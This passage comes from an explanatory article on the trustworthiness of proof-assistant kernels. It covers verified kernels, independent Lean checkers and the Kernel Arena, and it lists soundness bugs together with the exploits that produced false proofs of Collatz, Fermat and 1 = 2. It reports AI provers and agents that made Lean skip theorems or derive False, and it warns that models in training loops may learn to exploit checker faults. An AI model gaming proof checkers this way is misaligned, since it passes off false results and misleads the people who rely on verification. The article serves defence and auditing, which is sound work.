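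Candle applies this method to HOL Light. Oskar Abrahamsson, Myreen, Kumar and Thomas Sewell presented it in 2022 as a verified copy of HOL Light that accepts the same dialect of OCaml syntax. They proved in HOL4 that every fact the machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic. The proof assumes a set theory with an infinite set, which plays the same role as Harrison's large type. Another tool turns a function defined in HOL4 into CakeML code and proves that the code computes that function, which made hand translation unnecessary.

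Users of an LCF-style prover write tactics as programs, so Candle has to compile new code while it runs. The CakeML compiler is therefore part of the prover, and the soundness proof has to cover any program a user might type. It shows that no such program can create a value of type `thm` without calling the kernel, which rules out the kind of loophole that Pollack suspected in Standard ML.

### Isabelle's proof checker and Metamath Zero

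Isabelle normally discards its proofs, but it can record them as proof terms on request. In *Isabelle's Metalogic* (2021), Tobias Nipkow and Simon Roßkopf formalised the small logic in which Isabelle's users define all others. They also wrote a checker for its proof terms and proved in Isabelle/HOL that the checker accepts only terms that correspond to derivations. They used Isabelle to generate an ML program from the checker and ran it on several logics and libraries.

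This work leaves more to trust than Candle does. The code generator and the ML compiler have no comparable proof, and the theorem does not establish that the logic is consistent. The checker also treats definitions as axioms, so it would not have caught the circular definitions behind Kunčar and Popescu's contradiction. It protects against a fault in Isabelle's inference code, which is separate from the checker's specification and much larger.

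Metamath Zero, which Mario Carneiro introduced in 2020, is a deliberately minimal proof language whose checker can check the largest library of the older Metamath system in under 200 milliseconds. Carneiro planned to describe the x86 instruction set and the rules of Metamath Zero in the language itself, and then prove that a particular executable file accepts only valid proofs. The proof would be about the file's bytes, so a compiler could help produce them without being trusted.

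Metamath Zero's verification status is less clear than Candle's. The 2020 paper presented verification down to the binary as a goal. The speaker's biography for the January keynote *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) describes Metamath Zero as a language "which can verify the machine code of a proof checker for itself". This describes a capability of the language but does not establish that a proof for the whole checker is finished.

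### Lean4Lean

Lean's kernel is a C++ program. Carneiro rewrote it in Lean as Lean4Lean, following the original closely, and made sure it could handle all of Lean before trying to prove it correct. MetaRocq's team prioritized the proofs over full coverage of Rocq.

Carneiro (2025) reported in *Lean4Lean*, a conference abstract, that work on the kernel functions had "yet to properly begin". By the published version of 2026, Carneiro had verified the main body of the type checker. Its central four functions call one another. One infers types, one compares terms, and two reduce terms. The proofs show that if the inference function returns a type, the term has that type, and that if the comparison function returns true, the terms are equal by Lean's rules.

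These theorems need no normalisation axiom. Each of the four functions carries a counter and returns an error after 1,000 nested calls, so the program always stops. An axiom like MetaRocq's would be false here, because Thierry Coquand and Andreas Abel found a well-typed term whose reduction never ends under rules like Lean's.

Several gaps remain:

- Nothing about inductive types has a proof yet, although the program implements them in full.
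- The function that adds a new definition or theorem to the environment has no proof. A kernel cannot do its job without it, so the verified part is only a type checker for a fixed list of definitions.
- Unique typing, the property that any two types of a term are equal by Lean's rules, is a conjecture. Carneiro thought he had proved it in 2019, but a lemma in that proof was wrong. He still believes the property, and the consistency argument can do without it. The correctness of the checker can't.

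The verification has already exposed a soundness bug in Lean. Each expression carries a few packed bits of summary data, including the range of its unbound variables, which the kernel uses to skip work on terms without such variables. If this number was too large for its 20 bits, Lean printed an error message and continued with the value 0, which meant "no variables". Universe levels had a similar field. The operation `max(0, ...)` does not change a level's value, but applying it about 16.8 million times to a level variable `u` made Lean treat the result as if it contained no variable. One could then make two different universe levels equal. Carneiro found the bug when he could not prove a lemma, without running a test that triggered it.

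Lean's developers fixed the bug by making the program crash on overflow, which stops the exploit but complicates the proof. Carneiro's verification assumes that the stored number always equals the true range, but Lean can still prove from its definition that the number fits in 20 bits, which contradicts the assumption. No counterexample can occur in practice, because the program would crash first, but Lean's logic cannot express that. Until someone repairs this, the correctness theorems depend on an assumption from which Lean could prove anything. The detailed reasoning is still useful evidence, as the bug shows, but it is not yet a proof in the strict sense.

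Lean4Lean's page on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, links to a list of kernel bugs that the project has uncovered. Lean4Lean's own proofs did not cover inductive types or new declarations, so they did not rule out the proof of `False` that Stérin's search found in Lean4Lean itself.

### Verified cores for Agda and Martin-Löf type theory

Agda is a proof assistant and programming language with a type theory related to Rocq's, but it has no small separate kernel. The Agda Core project aims to supply one. *Building a Correct-by-Construction Type Checker for a Dependently Typed Core Language* (Liesnikov and Cockx, 2025) presents a checker, written in Agda, for part of Agda's internal language. It covers functions, universes, simple data types and case expressions. As in MetaRocq, the checker returns a typing derivation for each term it accepts. Annotations in the code mark the derivations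 as unnecessary at run time, so the compiled program doesn't build them.

Liesnikov and Cockx wanted something between a careful code review and MetaRocq, which they describe as work that takes teams many years. They therefore took the typing rules as given and proved none of the usual properties, such as type preservation. They proved their checker, Agda Core, sound with respect to those rules, but not complete. It has no positivity or termination check, so it can accept a "proof" of `False` that loops forever. Its soundness is therefore much weaker than Candle's. Carneiro's 2026 paper lists Agda Core as still in development.

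Other researchers have chosen a smaller language and proved more about it. Martin-Löf type theory, which Per Martin-Löf developed from the 1970s, is a common ancestor of the logics of Agda, Rocq and Lean. In *Martin-Löf à la Coq* (2024), Arthur Adjedj, Lennon-Bertrand and colleagues verified a type checker for a version with functions, pairs, natural numbers, equality and one universe. They proved normalisation in Coq rather than assuming it as an axiom, using a handful of universes to reason about a theory with one. This is Harrison's method applied to a different kind of logic. McTT, the kernel by Jang and colleagues, also comes from a Rocq development. Both final programs still depend on extraction to OCaml and on the OCaml compiler.

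### Why HOL reached machine code first

The projects differ in the strength of their theorems as well as in how close they get to the hardware:

| System | Verifying tool | Lowest level reached | Main assumption | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milawa | HOL4 | x86 machine code | The processor matches its model | 200 lines of C, user interface |
| HOL Light (Harrison) | HOL Light | Hand-made model of the OCaml code | A very large type, or no axiom of infinity in the target | Definitions, compiler |
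| Candle | HOL4 | Machine code | A set theory with an infinite set | Operating system, hardware |
| Isabelle's proof checker | Isabelle/HOL | Functions that Isabelle turns into ML | The logic's rules and the definitions are safe | Consistency, code generator, compiler |
| Lean4Lean | Lean | Lean functions | Unique typing, and a false assumption about stored data | Inductive types, new declarations, compiler |
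| Metamath Zero | Metamath Zero | x86 machine code, as a goal | The x86 model is right | Finished proof not confirmed |
| Agda Core | Agda | Agda functions | The typing rules are right | Completeness, positivity, termination, parser |
| McTT | Rocq | Functions extracted to OCaml | Rocq is sound | Lexer, printer, extraction, compiler |

Every row also assumes that the verifying tool accepted no false proof.

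HOL Light's kernel is easier to verify than Rocq's, partly because it is far smaller and partly because it is LCF-style. Verifying an LCF-style kernel means showing that each of its functions produces only what its inference rule permits. A kernel for Rocq or Lean receives a finished term and has to reconstruct the derivation, which includes determining where to compare types and how far to reduce them. Proving that it does this correctly requires confluence, type preservation or unique typing, each a large theorem about the whole calculus. MetaRocq's team spent years on these theorems, and some are still open for Lean.

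HOL's disadvantage at long calculations may be shrinking. In 2023 Abrahamsson and Myreen added a function for fast computation to Candle's kernel and extended the soundness proof to cover it. The function sped up some calculations by several orders of magnitude. Rocq's fast evaluators have no such proof, but they handle a much richer language, so Candle's success doesn't mean they would be easy to verify.

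The third, practical advantage is that CakeML and Candle's kernel were both verified in HOL4, so the theorems about the compiler and the kernel can be combined without translation. Some of the same people worked on both, and Myreen also worked on Milawa. Rocq has most of the corresponding pieces: a verified checker, verified erasure, CertiCoq and CompCert. Nobody has yet combined them into one theorem about a binary of the checker, and even that theorem would depend on MetaRocq's assumptions about normalisation and the guard condition. Lean is further from such a theorem because its compiler has no correctness proof and its programs can call arbitrary C code.

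## Checking one proof with several kernels

Until someone verifies a complete kernel for Rocq or Lean, users can run the same proof through more than one checker, which doesn't require proving anything about the checkers themselves. If the checkers have different faults, they are less likely to all accept a false proof. When two checkers disagree about a proof, their developers know where to look for a mistake. A second checker adds less protection the more it has in common with the first.

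### Rechecking compiled files in Rocq

When Rocq compiles a file, it saves the accepted definitions and proof terms in binary form. The program `rocqchk`, formerly `coqchk`, loads these compiled files and all their dependencies and rechecks the terms from scratch. It doesn't run proof scripts or load plugins, so they can't interfere with this second check. It can also list the axioms in use and any definitions accepted with the universe, guard or positivity check switched off.

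`coqchk` used to have its own copy of much of the kernel, without the fast evaluators. The developers later replaced most of that copy with calls to the kernel's own modules, so they no longer had to fix every bug twice. The checker still has separate code for reading files, checking that their data has the expected shape, and comparing each stored inductive type with what the kernel would compute. But for typing, conversion, universes and the guard condition, it uses the same OCaml functions as `Qed`.

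`rocqchk` therefore catches faults in the software around the rules well. It exposed the universe constraints that Coq was failing to save, and it rejects the file for which `Print Assumptions` gives a wrong report. It offers almost no protection against a wrong rule. If the guard checker accepts a function that never terminates, `rocqchk` accepts it too, because it runs the same guard checker. The nearest thing to a separately written kernel for Rocq is MetaRocq's checker, but it takes the guard condition as given.

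### Lean's independent kernels and the Arena

Lean has a similar program, `leanchecker`, which replays compiled files through the official kernel. Other people have also written several kernels for Lean. Slides by Lean's developers from June 2026 list nanobruijn, written in Rust, alongside nanoda, Lean4Lean and the official kernel. These programs read an export, a file that spells out every declaration in a simple fixed format, so someone writing a new kernel can ignore Lean's parser, tactics and notation.

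The Lean Kernel Arena is a public website that runs many checkers on the same exports. Some of its tests contain correct proofs, which a checker should accept, and others contain faulty ones. For every inductive type, Lean's kernel generates a recursor, which is an induction principle like `nat_ind` together with rules for computing with it. The export includes a copy of these rules. A checker should construct the rules itself from the type's constructors and compare them with the exported copy. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* is meant to catch a checker that mistakenly compares the exported copy with itself.

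The test file changes the rule for successors so that it always returns the result for zero. Lean defines addition by recursion on the second argument, so under the altered rule `m + S n` computes to `m`, and 1 + 1 = 1. But Lean's kernels have built-in arithmetic for concrete numerals, which gives 1 + 1 = 2. A checker that accepts the altered rule can therefore be made to accept a proof that 1 = 2.

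A good Arena score is limited evidence that a checker is correct, because the tests only cover faults that someone has already thought of. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* reports that sonanoda rejected all 49 faulty proofs and accepted 100 of 102 correct ones, but its developer calls it experimental and unsuitable for production. Sonanoda is also a fork of nanoda with a shortcut for comparing terms that contain proofs, so the two programs share any faults in the inherited code. The Arena therefore provides fewer independent checks than it has entries.

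### Why the check should run in a separate process

Compiling a Lean file can run arbitrary code, because tactics are programs and a file can define new ones. The kernel runs in the same process. Hostile code could overwrite the kernel's memory, add an unchecked theorem to the library, or change the command that lists axioms, so nothing the process reports afterwards is reliable.

Code that isn't hostile can cause problems too. In 2025 a prover from DeepSeek produced a "proof" in which an ordinary tactic caused Lean to skip the theorem. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, pointed out that replaying the compiled file with `lean4checker`, the predecessor of `leanchecker`, would not have been enough, because that program didn't check that the theorem was there. He proposed an official tool that would compare an exported proof with a reference statement from the person who set the problem,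 and check the proof's axioms. In the same discussion, Niels Voss warned that a Lean file could alter the installed copy of Lean while appearing to repair it, which would corrupt later checks too. He concluded that in extreme cases people should check a proof on a different machine from the one that ran its tactics.

Lean's developers now recommend `comparator` for checking proofs whose author may be dishonest. It exports the proof, compares the statement with a reference, and checks the exported declarations in a fresh process, which reads the author's data but runs none of the author's code. The export's simple format also makes it safer to read than a compiled file, which is closer to a copy of a program's memory. Rocq's developers found that a doctored compiled file could make `coqchk` run arbitrary code.

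A Lean bug from July 2026 shows how isolation can protect proof checking. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's kernel rejected definitions and theorems that contained a free variable, meaning one that nothing in the term introduces, but it skipped this check for opaque definitions, whose values it never unfolds. According to the release notes in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), a malicious program could exploit the omission to prove `False`, but only from inside the kernel's own process. Such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted, so the developers did not consider the bug a new kind of attack. People who used `comparator` were safe.

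Other faults survive the export because the kernel wrongly accepts the exported proof itself. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists five confirmed soundness faults, including Hulin's. Three did not affect users of `comparator`. The other two affected only those `comparator` users who did not also run an external checker such as nanoda. One of these two allowed the most widely discussed false proof of the summer.

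### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar, who worked on the verified kernels for HOL, published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The "disproof" had no gaps or extra axioms, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted it.

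Lean's developers later published a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of `False` and reported it on 28 July. The developers had a fix an hour later.

The fault was in the treatment of nested inductive types, in which the new type appears inside another inductive type. Here is a harmless example in Lean:

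```
inductive Box (A : Type) (b : Nat) where
  | empty
  | full (content : A)

inductive Tree where
  | node (left right : Box Tree 5)
```

A node of a `Tree` holds two boxes, each of which is empty or contains another tree. To process this definition, the kernel replaces `Box Tree 5` with an auxiliary type made for the purpose:

```
BoxTree
  | empty
  | full (content : Tree)
```

The parameter `b`, here 5, has disappeared because neither constructor of `Box` has a field that mentions it. The kernel checked the auxiliary type but not the 5, so anyone could put an expression there that broke the typing rules. Lean's ordinary front end would catch this, so exploiting the bug required a metaprogram that sent the definition straight to the kernel. Once the kernel had accepted the definition, the bad expression was part of an ordinary export, and checking that export in a fresh process did not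 catch it. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) demonstrates a proof of 0 = 1 that both the official kernel and `leanchecker` accepted.

Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* describes the expression hidden in this position in Kumar's proof. It was a projection, which reads a field of a record, and it treated a record of type `W` as if it had the unrelated type `C`. Such mistakes are dangerous because the same field can hold different kinds of data in the two types. For instance, if the field of `C` holds a proof of 0 = 1 and the field of `W` holds the number 7, then reading a `W` as a `C` makes 7 count as a proof of 0 = 1. The bad projection was disguised using a collision between hashes, the short numbers that a checker computes from expressions to compare them quickly.

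Nanoda did check the parameter, so it did not have the official kernel's fault. But the version in use did not check that the type named in a projection was the type of the record, so it accepted the bad expression. Jeremy Chen had reported this unrelated fault, and nanoda's developer, Chris Bailey, had a fix about a week before Gopinathan's report. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the disproof. The postmortem makes clear that the episode involved two flaws, although Brossard presents it as a single flaw that independent rechecking was not enough to catch.

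Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, though he couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested instead that models strong enough to find such faults had only just become available.

Lean4Lean had the same fault as the official kernel because Carneiro had ported its code for inductive types from that kernel. In the Arena's current results for this test, 15 of 19 entries reject the false proof. Only two accept it, an old version of the official kernel and an entry called `parse-only`. Brossard's advisory of 2 August stated that no stable release had the fix, but the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) records a stable release with the fix five days earlier. It advises anyone who must guard against malicious proofs to update nanoda too.

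### How often two checkers fail together

Engineers have long used several versions of a program to guard against mistakes in any one of them, and the benefit depends on whether the versions fail on different inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification without working together, and Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random inputs. The programs were good, and six of them never failed. But failures coincided far more often than they would have if they were independent, and on some inputs as many as eight versions were wrong at once. Some parts of the problem were difficult, and different people made mistakes in the same places.

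Lean kernel developers face a similar difficulty, and they can also read each other's code. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026) documents a bogus proof that passed both the official kernel and nanoda because of what appears to be the same mistake. Like Rocq, Lean restricts what a program may extract from a proof, so its kernel has to determine which types are propositions. It did this by computing as far as it could and then checking for the sort `Prop`. If the computation got stuck before reaching any sort, the kernel should have reported an error, but it treated the type as not being a proposition and didn't apply the restriction. The official kernel had a second copy of the faulty test in its code for inductive types, and that copy needed a separate repair.

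Other faults repaired in the same release did not spread to nanoda:

| Fault in the official kernel | Would a second kernel catch it? |
|---|---|
| Wrong test for propositions | Nanoda accepted the bogus proof; the developers believe Lean4Lean would not |
| Remembered comparisons that gave wrong answers | Nanoda rejected both known exploits |
| Overflow in Lean's memory management | Yes, if it doesn't use Lean's runtime system |
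| Errors in old versions of GMP, a library for large numbers | Yes, if it doesn't use GMP |

The fault in the second row shows the difference between isolation and independence. Lean's test for equality by computation can miss some equalities, so it may confirm that a = b and b = c but not that a = c. To save time, the kernel recorded groups of terms it had found equal. Once a, b and c were in one group, it accepted a = c, so its result depended on which comparisons it had already made. An agent at OpenAI used this to make the kernel build a recursor whose type required an induction hypothesis that its computation rule left out. The agent then derived `False` from that mismatch.

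Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* records that affected versions of the official kernel rebuilt the same broken recursor when they replayed the export. Using a clean process didn't catch the error because it ran the same code on the same data. Nanoda constructs the recursor independently and rejects the file. Two other entries, rpylean and nyaya, still accept it, so checking a proof with a separate codebase doesn't guarantee that the error will be caught.

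### Why failure rates don't describe a search

Invented numbers show how much dependence can matter. Suppose that two checkers each wrongly accept 1 in 1,000 of the faulty proofs they receive. If their failures are independent, both accept a faulty proof with probability

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

Now suppose that when the first checker fails, the second also fails one time in ten. Then the probability is

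1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000.

The second checker still helps, but out of a million faulty proofs, about 100 would get past both checkers, compared with about one if the checkers were independent.

Both results are averages over ordinary faulty proofs, such as the mistakes people make while trying to prove true theorems. They are a poor guide to how often a program will succeed if it keeps trying until something passes. If each random attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of passing, a million attempts have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. A model that can read the source code of both checkers will choose its attempts much better than at random. Once it finds a proof of `False` that both checkers accept, it can use that proof to get any false statement past them.

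In the Collatz case, the official kernel and nanoda also had different faults, as the argument for redundancy requires, but Kumar's proof combined them. The official kernel ignored one expression, which happened to be of a kind that nanoda checked incorrectly. Even kernels with statistically independent faults give limited protection if somebody can combine those faults in a single proof.

Using several kernels still makes such a search harder, because it has to find compatible faults in all of them. In this case, repairing one of the two checkers was enough to stop the proof from passing both. The postmortem concludes that independent checking still works, since it took two separate bugs to defeat it. That is fair if users keep every checker up to date, but it also assumes that two such bugs are hard to find, which is becoming less true. Brossard quotes Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean,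 on the Collatz case: "This is going to keep happening. AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs".

### Many kernels or one verified kernel

De Moura's answer is more kernels. Anyone can write one and submit it to the Arena, and a disagreement between two kernels can reveal a bug that neither would have exposed alone. After the Collatz case, Lean's developers promised to invest in more independent implementations. Trail of Bits, the security company that published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), also called for more work on alternative kernels. It had found a fault in Lean's compiled string code that shows up as an extra axiom. Hindustan Times likewise says the recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis can be trusted because a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another. This is mostly right for accidental errors, though the faulty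 test for propositions is a clear exception.

Within the limits of its soundness theorem, a verified kernel is sound on every possible input, including those a hostile program has chosen carefully. No number of unverified kernels can offer that guarantee. An attempt to prove the official kernel's treatment of inductive types sound would have failed at the unchecked parameter, even if nobody had thought to test it.

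But problems have occurred within those limits. Lean4Lean's proofs did not cover inductive types when the Collatz disproof appeared, and MetaRocq's do not cover the guard condition. Separately written kernels can already check both features. They can also protect against faults in the software that runs a kernel. A proof about Lean4Lean's functions assumes that Lean's runtime system executes them correctly, and the overflow in memory management could have made that assumption false. A kernel written in Rust doesn't use that runtime system, so it provides a useful check even if nothing has been proved about the kernel itself.

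It is best to include a verified kernel, because its correctness theorem and the other kernels protect against different faults. Until Lean has a verified kernel that covers the whole language, the official kernel together with a current version of nanoda is the best check available to most Lean users. Developers can also build some redundancy into a single kernel. Since August 2026, Lean's official kernel has checked each recursor after generating it, confirming that the recursor has a proper type and that each computation rule returns a result of the type specified by the recursor's type. This check would have caught the missing induction hypothesis even though the faulty comparison came earlier.

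Running a second checker takes extra time, which matters most in AI training, where the pressure to find a checker's faults is greatest. In the discussion of Rute's proposal, Bailey argued that a complete recheck suits a high-profile result but takes too long on large projects to be part of an AI training loop. A company may therefore use only the fastest check during training, and a model could learn to exploit that check's faults long before anyone runs a more careful one.

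## What an accepted proof leaves unproved

Even a faultless kernel would establish only that a term proves a formal statement under the definitions and axioms in force. The statement may not express what its author meant. The proof may depend on a false assumption, or on a result from a program outside the kernel. The screen may also show a different formula from the one the kernel checked.

### A sorting function that returns nothing

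Suppose a programmer wants a verified function for sorting lists of numbers and writes this specification in Rocq:

```
From Stdlib Require Import List Sorted Permutation.
Import ListNotations.

Definition sorts (f : list nat -> list nat) : Prop :=
  forall l, Sorted le (f l).

Theorem cheat : sorts (fun _ => []).
Proof. intro l. constructor. Qed.
```

`Sorted le` means that each number in a list is at most as large as the next. The function in `cheat` ignores its input and returns the empty list, which has no elements to be out of order, so the kernel correctly accepts the theorem.

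It isn't enough to add that the output must be as long as the input, because a function that returns a list of zeros would pass. Nor is it enough to require the same numbers in both lists, because a function that drops duplicates could turn `[2; 1; 2]` into `[1; 2]`. The output has to contain the same numbers, each the same number of times:

```
Definition sorts (f : list nat -> list nat) : Prop :=
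  forall l, Sorted le (f l) /\ Permutation l (f l).
```

The cheat now fails on the list `[0]`, since the empty list is not a rearrangement of it.

To find out whether anything else is missing from the specification, the programmer can try to prove that any two functions meeting it always return the same result for the same input. This is true for a function that sorts numbers, because the first element of the output must be the smallest number in the input, the second must be the smallest of the rest, and so on. The proof would fail for a function that sorts emails by date, because two emails with the same date could come out in either order. A user who cares about that order has to add a requirement. Neither specification limits how long the function may take.

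Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) discusses the function `leftpad`, which adds characters to the front of a text until it reaches a given width. Several people have proved versions of it correct. Their theorems are about the length of the text, by whatever definition of length the author chose, but users want the text to line up on the screen. The Lean version adds too few dashes in front of a Hebrew letter with several marks attached. The property users want is hard to state, because alignment can depend on the font, and it would be hard to prove, since the core Unicode specification is 1,243 pages long.

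A theorem can also be empty because nothing satisfies its hypotheses. For example, `forall n : nat, n < 0 -> n = 7` is true because no natural number is below 0. The problem is easy to see here, but a contradiction between two conditions in a long model of an operating system is much harder to spot. Proving that at least one example meets all the hypotheses rules this out.

The risk is greater when the person who supplies the proof also supplies part of the statement. *Comparator*, the documentation of Lean's tool for judging submitted proofs, gives the example of a challenge to prove `RiemannHypothesis ↔ ChallengeSolution`, where the solver must define `ChallengeSolution`. The intended answer is `True` or `False`, but a solver could define it as `RiemannHypothesis` and prove in one step that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. The documentation therefore requires a person or another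 program to examine every definition that a solver fills in.

### Axioms, admitted lemmas and switched-off checks

Rocq lets a user postpone a proof with `Admitted`, which stores the statement as an axiom. Later theorems can use it like any other lemma:

```
Lemma helper : forall n : nat, n * n = n.
Admitted.

Theorem three_squared : 3 * 3 = 3.
Proof. apply helper. Qed.

Print Assumptions three_squared.
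```

The last command lists `helper` and its statement under the heading "Axioms". As Coq's *Vernacular commands* explains, `Print Assumptions` shows all the axioms, parameters and variables that a theorem depends on, including those it uses only through other lemmas. If there are none, Rocq prints "Closed under the global context". Hypotheses inside the statement, such as `n < 0` above, don't appear in the list.

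Someone still has to judge the axioms a proof relies on, and even a reasonable axiom can conflict with one of Coq's settings. According to Coq's list of critical bugs, the library for real numbers once had axioms that were inconsistent with the option that makes `Set` impredicative.

Users can also switch off the guard, positivity and universe checks with commands that SimonBoulier (2019) added to Coq in *Controlling typing flags with commands (no attribute)*. Rocq records with each definition which checks were off, so `Print Assumptions` can report, for instance, that the function `boom` is "assumed to be guarded".

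The record can get lost, as in the fault described earlier, in which a functor copies a proof of `False` without the record that universe checking was off. The functor looks like this:

```
Module Type Claim.
  Parameter Inline bad : False.
End Claim.

Module Use (C : Claim).
  Definition result : False := C.bad.
End Use.
```

Here `bad` stands for that proof. Without `Inline`, `result` would refer to `bad` by name, and `Print Assumptions` would follow the reference and find the record. VulnCheck lists versions up to 9.2.0 as affected, and Coq's developers trace the fault to version 8.6.

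The developers' list contains a second unfixed fault of this kind, in which `Print Assumptions` fails to report that universe checking was off while Rocq applied a functor. They date it to version 8.11 or earlier and link it to the change that introduced Boulier's commands. In a third case, now fixed, Rocq lost its record of unsafe settings when the user closed a section. `coqchk` catches both unfixed faults, so an audit should include it as well as `Print Assumptions`.

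### A few lines that "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem

In September 2026 Trail of Bits published a very short Lean "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's genuine formalisation is 13 million lines long. Lean 4.33.1 still marked the short version with the two blue ticks that indicate a finished proof.

The trick uses `native_decide`, a tactic that proves a fact by running compiled code. This is much faster than the kernel's own evaluation, but the kernel doesn't repeat the calculation. Lean adds the result as an axiom. The method is safe only if the compiled code always agrees with the logical definitions, and for one function that cuts a piece out of a text, it didn't:

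1. Trail of Bits asked for a one-byte piece at a position far beyond the end of the text "a truly marvelous proof".
2. By the logical definition, the piece is empty, and Lean's ordinary evaluation proves this.
3. The compiled code returned the whole text, so `native_decide` proved that the piece equals the whole text.
4. The empty text therefore equals a text that isn't empty. This is a contradiction, and Fermat's Last Theorem follows from it, like everything else.

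Trail of Bits, which found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code, stresses that the kernel was not at fault. Besides Lean's three standard axioms, the command `#print axioms` lists `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`, an axiom that records the result of the compiled calculation. Lean's developers merged a fix for the underlying memory error about three hours after the report, but the disagreement between the definition and the compiled code took five days to repair.

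An automatic audit could still miss the extra axiom. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* tells readers to look for the name `Lean.trustCompiler`. But Lean changed these axioms in version 4.29, and their names now include the theorem's own name, according to *verify proof*, the documentation for Axiom's proof-checking service. A script that rejects only the old name would accept the false proof of Fermat's theorem. Permitting only the three standard axioms is safer. Axiom also warns against permitting new axioms by a pattern in their names when the code is untrusted, because an attacker can give a malicious axiom a matching name.

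Rocq users get less warning because a proof that uses `vm_compute` or `native_compute` contains a cast but no additional axiom, so `Print Assumptions` doesn't list the evaluator. Rechecking the file with `coqchk`, which has neither evaluator, removes the dependence on them if the calculation is short enough to finish without them.

### Formulas that mislead the reader

The prover HOL Light can produce a theorem that it displays like this:

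```
|- ?x. !y. y = x
```

HOL Light can display a true theorem so that it looks like a false one. Adams explains how in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*. The user creates a variable whose name is the text `!y. y` and proves that some x is equal to this variable, which is trivially true. HOL Light then prints the theorem as `?x. x = !y. y`. Since `?x` means "there is an x" and `!y` means "for every y", the line appears to state, for natural numbers, that some number is equal to every number. Every inference is correct, but the variable's name looks like part of the formula. HOL Light also leaves out types when it prints a theorem, so a fact about a type with only one element can look like a fact about all types.

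Pollack had drawn attention to this problem in 1997. People read a line of text, while the checker works on a tree of symbols. A reader who doesn't know how the two are related can't use the checker's result, however reliable. Pollack wanted every checker to support an official notation with a simple, formally explained grammar. Wiedijk's *Pollack-inconsistency* (2012) named the problem after him. Kubota quotes the corresponding requirement, that a system should correctly parse the formulas it has printed. HOL Light does not meet this requirement, because typing in the line above produces the false statement. Meeting the requirement is not enough, because a system that printed `True` as `False` and parsed `False` as `True` would also meet it.

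A theorem in Rocq can also appear to state something it doesn't. Rocq allows letters from other alphabets in names, so an author can write `False` with a Cyrillic "а" and define it as another name for `True`. Turning off special notation with `Set Printing All` doesn't expose this. A sceptic should instead type the statement in their own file, before loading the author's notation, and have Rocq confirm that the author's theorem proves it.

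### Auditing a large formalisation

In 2016 Mark Adams complained that the largest formalisations had received little or no independent scrutiny. His main example was Flyspeck, Thomas Hales's project to formalise his proof of the Kepler conjecture, that equal spheres cannot be packed more densely than the way grocers stack oranges. Flyspeck has about 500,000 lines of proof script. Hales paid outside contributors a bounty for each lemma. The complete proof is spread over around 600 sessions of HOL Light and a program generated with Isabelle, and takes about 5,000 hours to run.

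Besides the faults described above, Adams worries that a project may not rebuild at all, or that two sessions may give the same name different definitions. He thinks an auditor should assume malice, since a contributor might exploit a loophole for money or recognition. His audit has three stages:

1. Rebuild the project with its own prover and identify the final theorem.
2. Export the individual proof steps and replay them all in a single session of another prover that the auditor trusts, or preferably in more than one.
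3. In that session, examine the display settings, the axioms, the final statement and every definition on which the statement depends.

The auditor never has to read the proof scripts. To audit the main part of Flyspeck, Adams exported the proof from HOL Light and replayed it in HOL Zero, a small prover he had designed to print formulas unambiguously. The export took about seven hours and the replay about six. The replay added no axioms, and HOL Zero displayed the same final theorem as HOL Light.

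He then began to read the definitions. Flyspeck represents an arrangement of spheres of radius 1 by the set of their centres. The set counts as a packing if any two distinct centres are at least 2 apart, so that the spheres don't overlap. The formal conjecture states that for every packing there is a constant c such that, for every r ≥ 1, a ball of radius r contains at most

πr³/√18 + cr²

centres. Dividing by r³ gives π/√18 + c/r. The second term shrinks to nothing as r grows, and π/√18, about 74 per cent, is the density of the grocer's stack. The formal statement therefore matches the informal one, as long as definitions such as those of "ball" and "distance" are also right.

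Adams's audit of Flyspeck was only partial. The theorem he checked still assumed the results of the project's three large computations, and he hadn't reviewed all the definitions. He had also worked on Flyspeck, so he didn't count as an independent auditor.

A puzzle in Adams's paper shows why he prefers this method to reading scripts. He altered a Flyspeck lemma by changing an exponent from 2 to 4, which made it false, and challenged readers to work out how HOL Light could still prove it. One of the project's own files defines a function called `eval` that bypasses OCaml's type system. Adams had added an innocent-looking line of data and used `eval` to turn it into the "theorem" x⁴ = x². More than 30 other places in the scripts use the name `eval` for something unrelated, so even an auditor who knew about the function could have missed this use. In the version of HOL Light that exports proofs,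 the altered file doesn't build.

Coq could already export proofs, but Adams found that its checker, `coqchk`, printed the names of the theorems it had checked without their statements, which an auditor needs.

### Checking a proof from an untrusted source

How much checking a proof needs depends on who wrote it. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. For honest work, the blue ticks and the list of axioms are usually enough. Rechecking the compiled files also catches proofs that bypassed the kernel. For malicious work, the reference recommends `comparator`. Combined with the instructions in *Comparator*, the procedure is:

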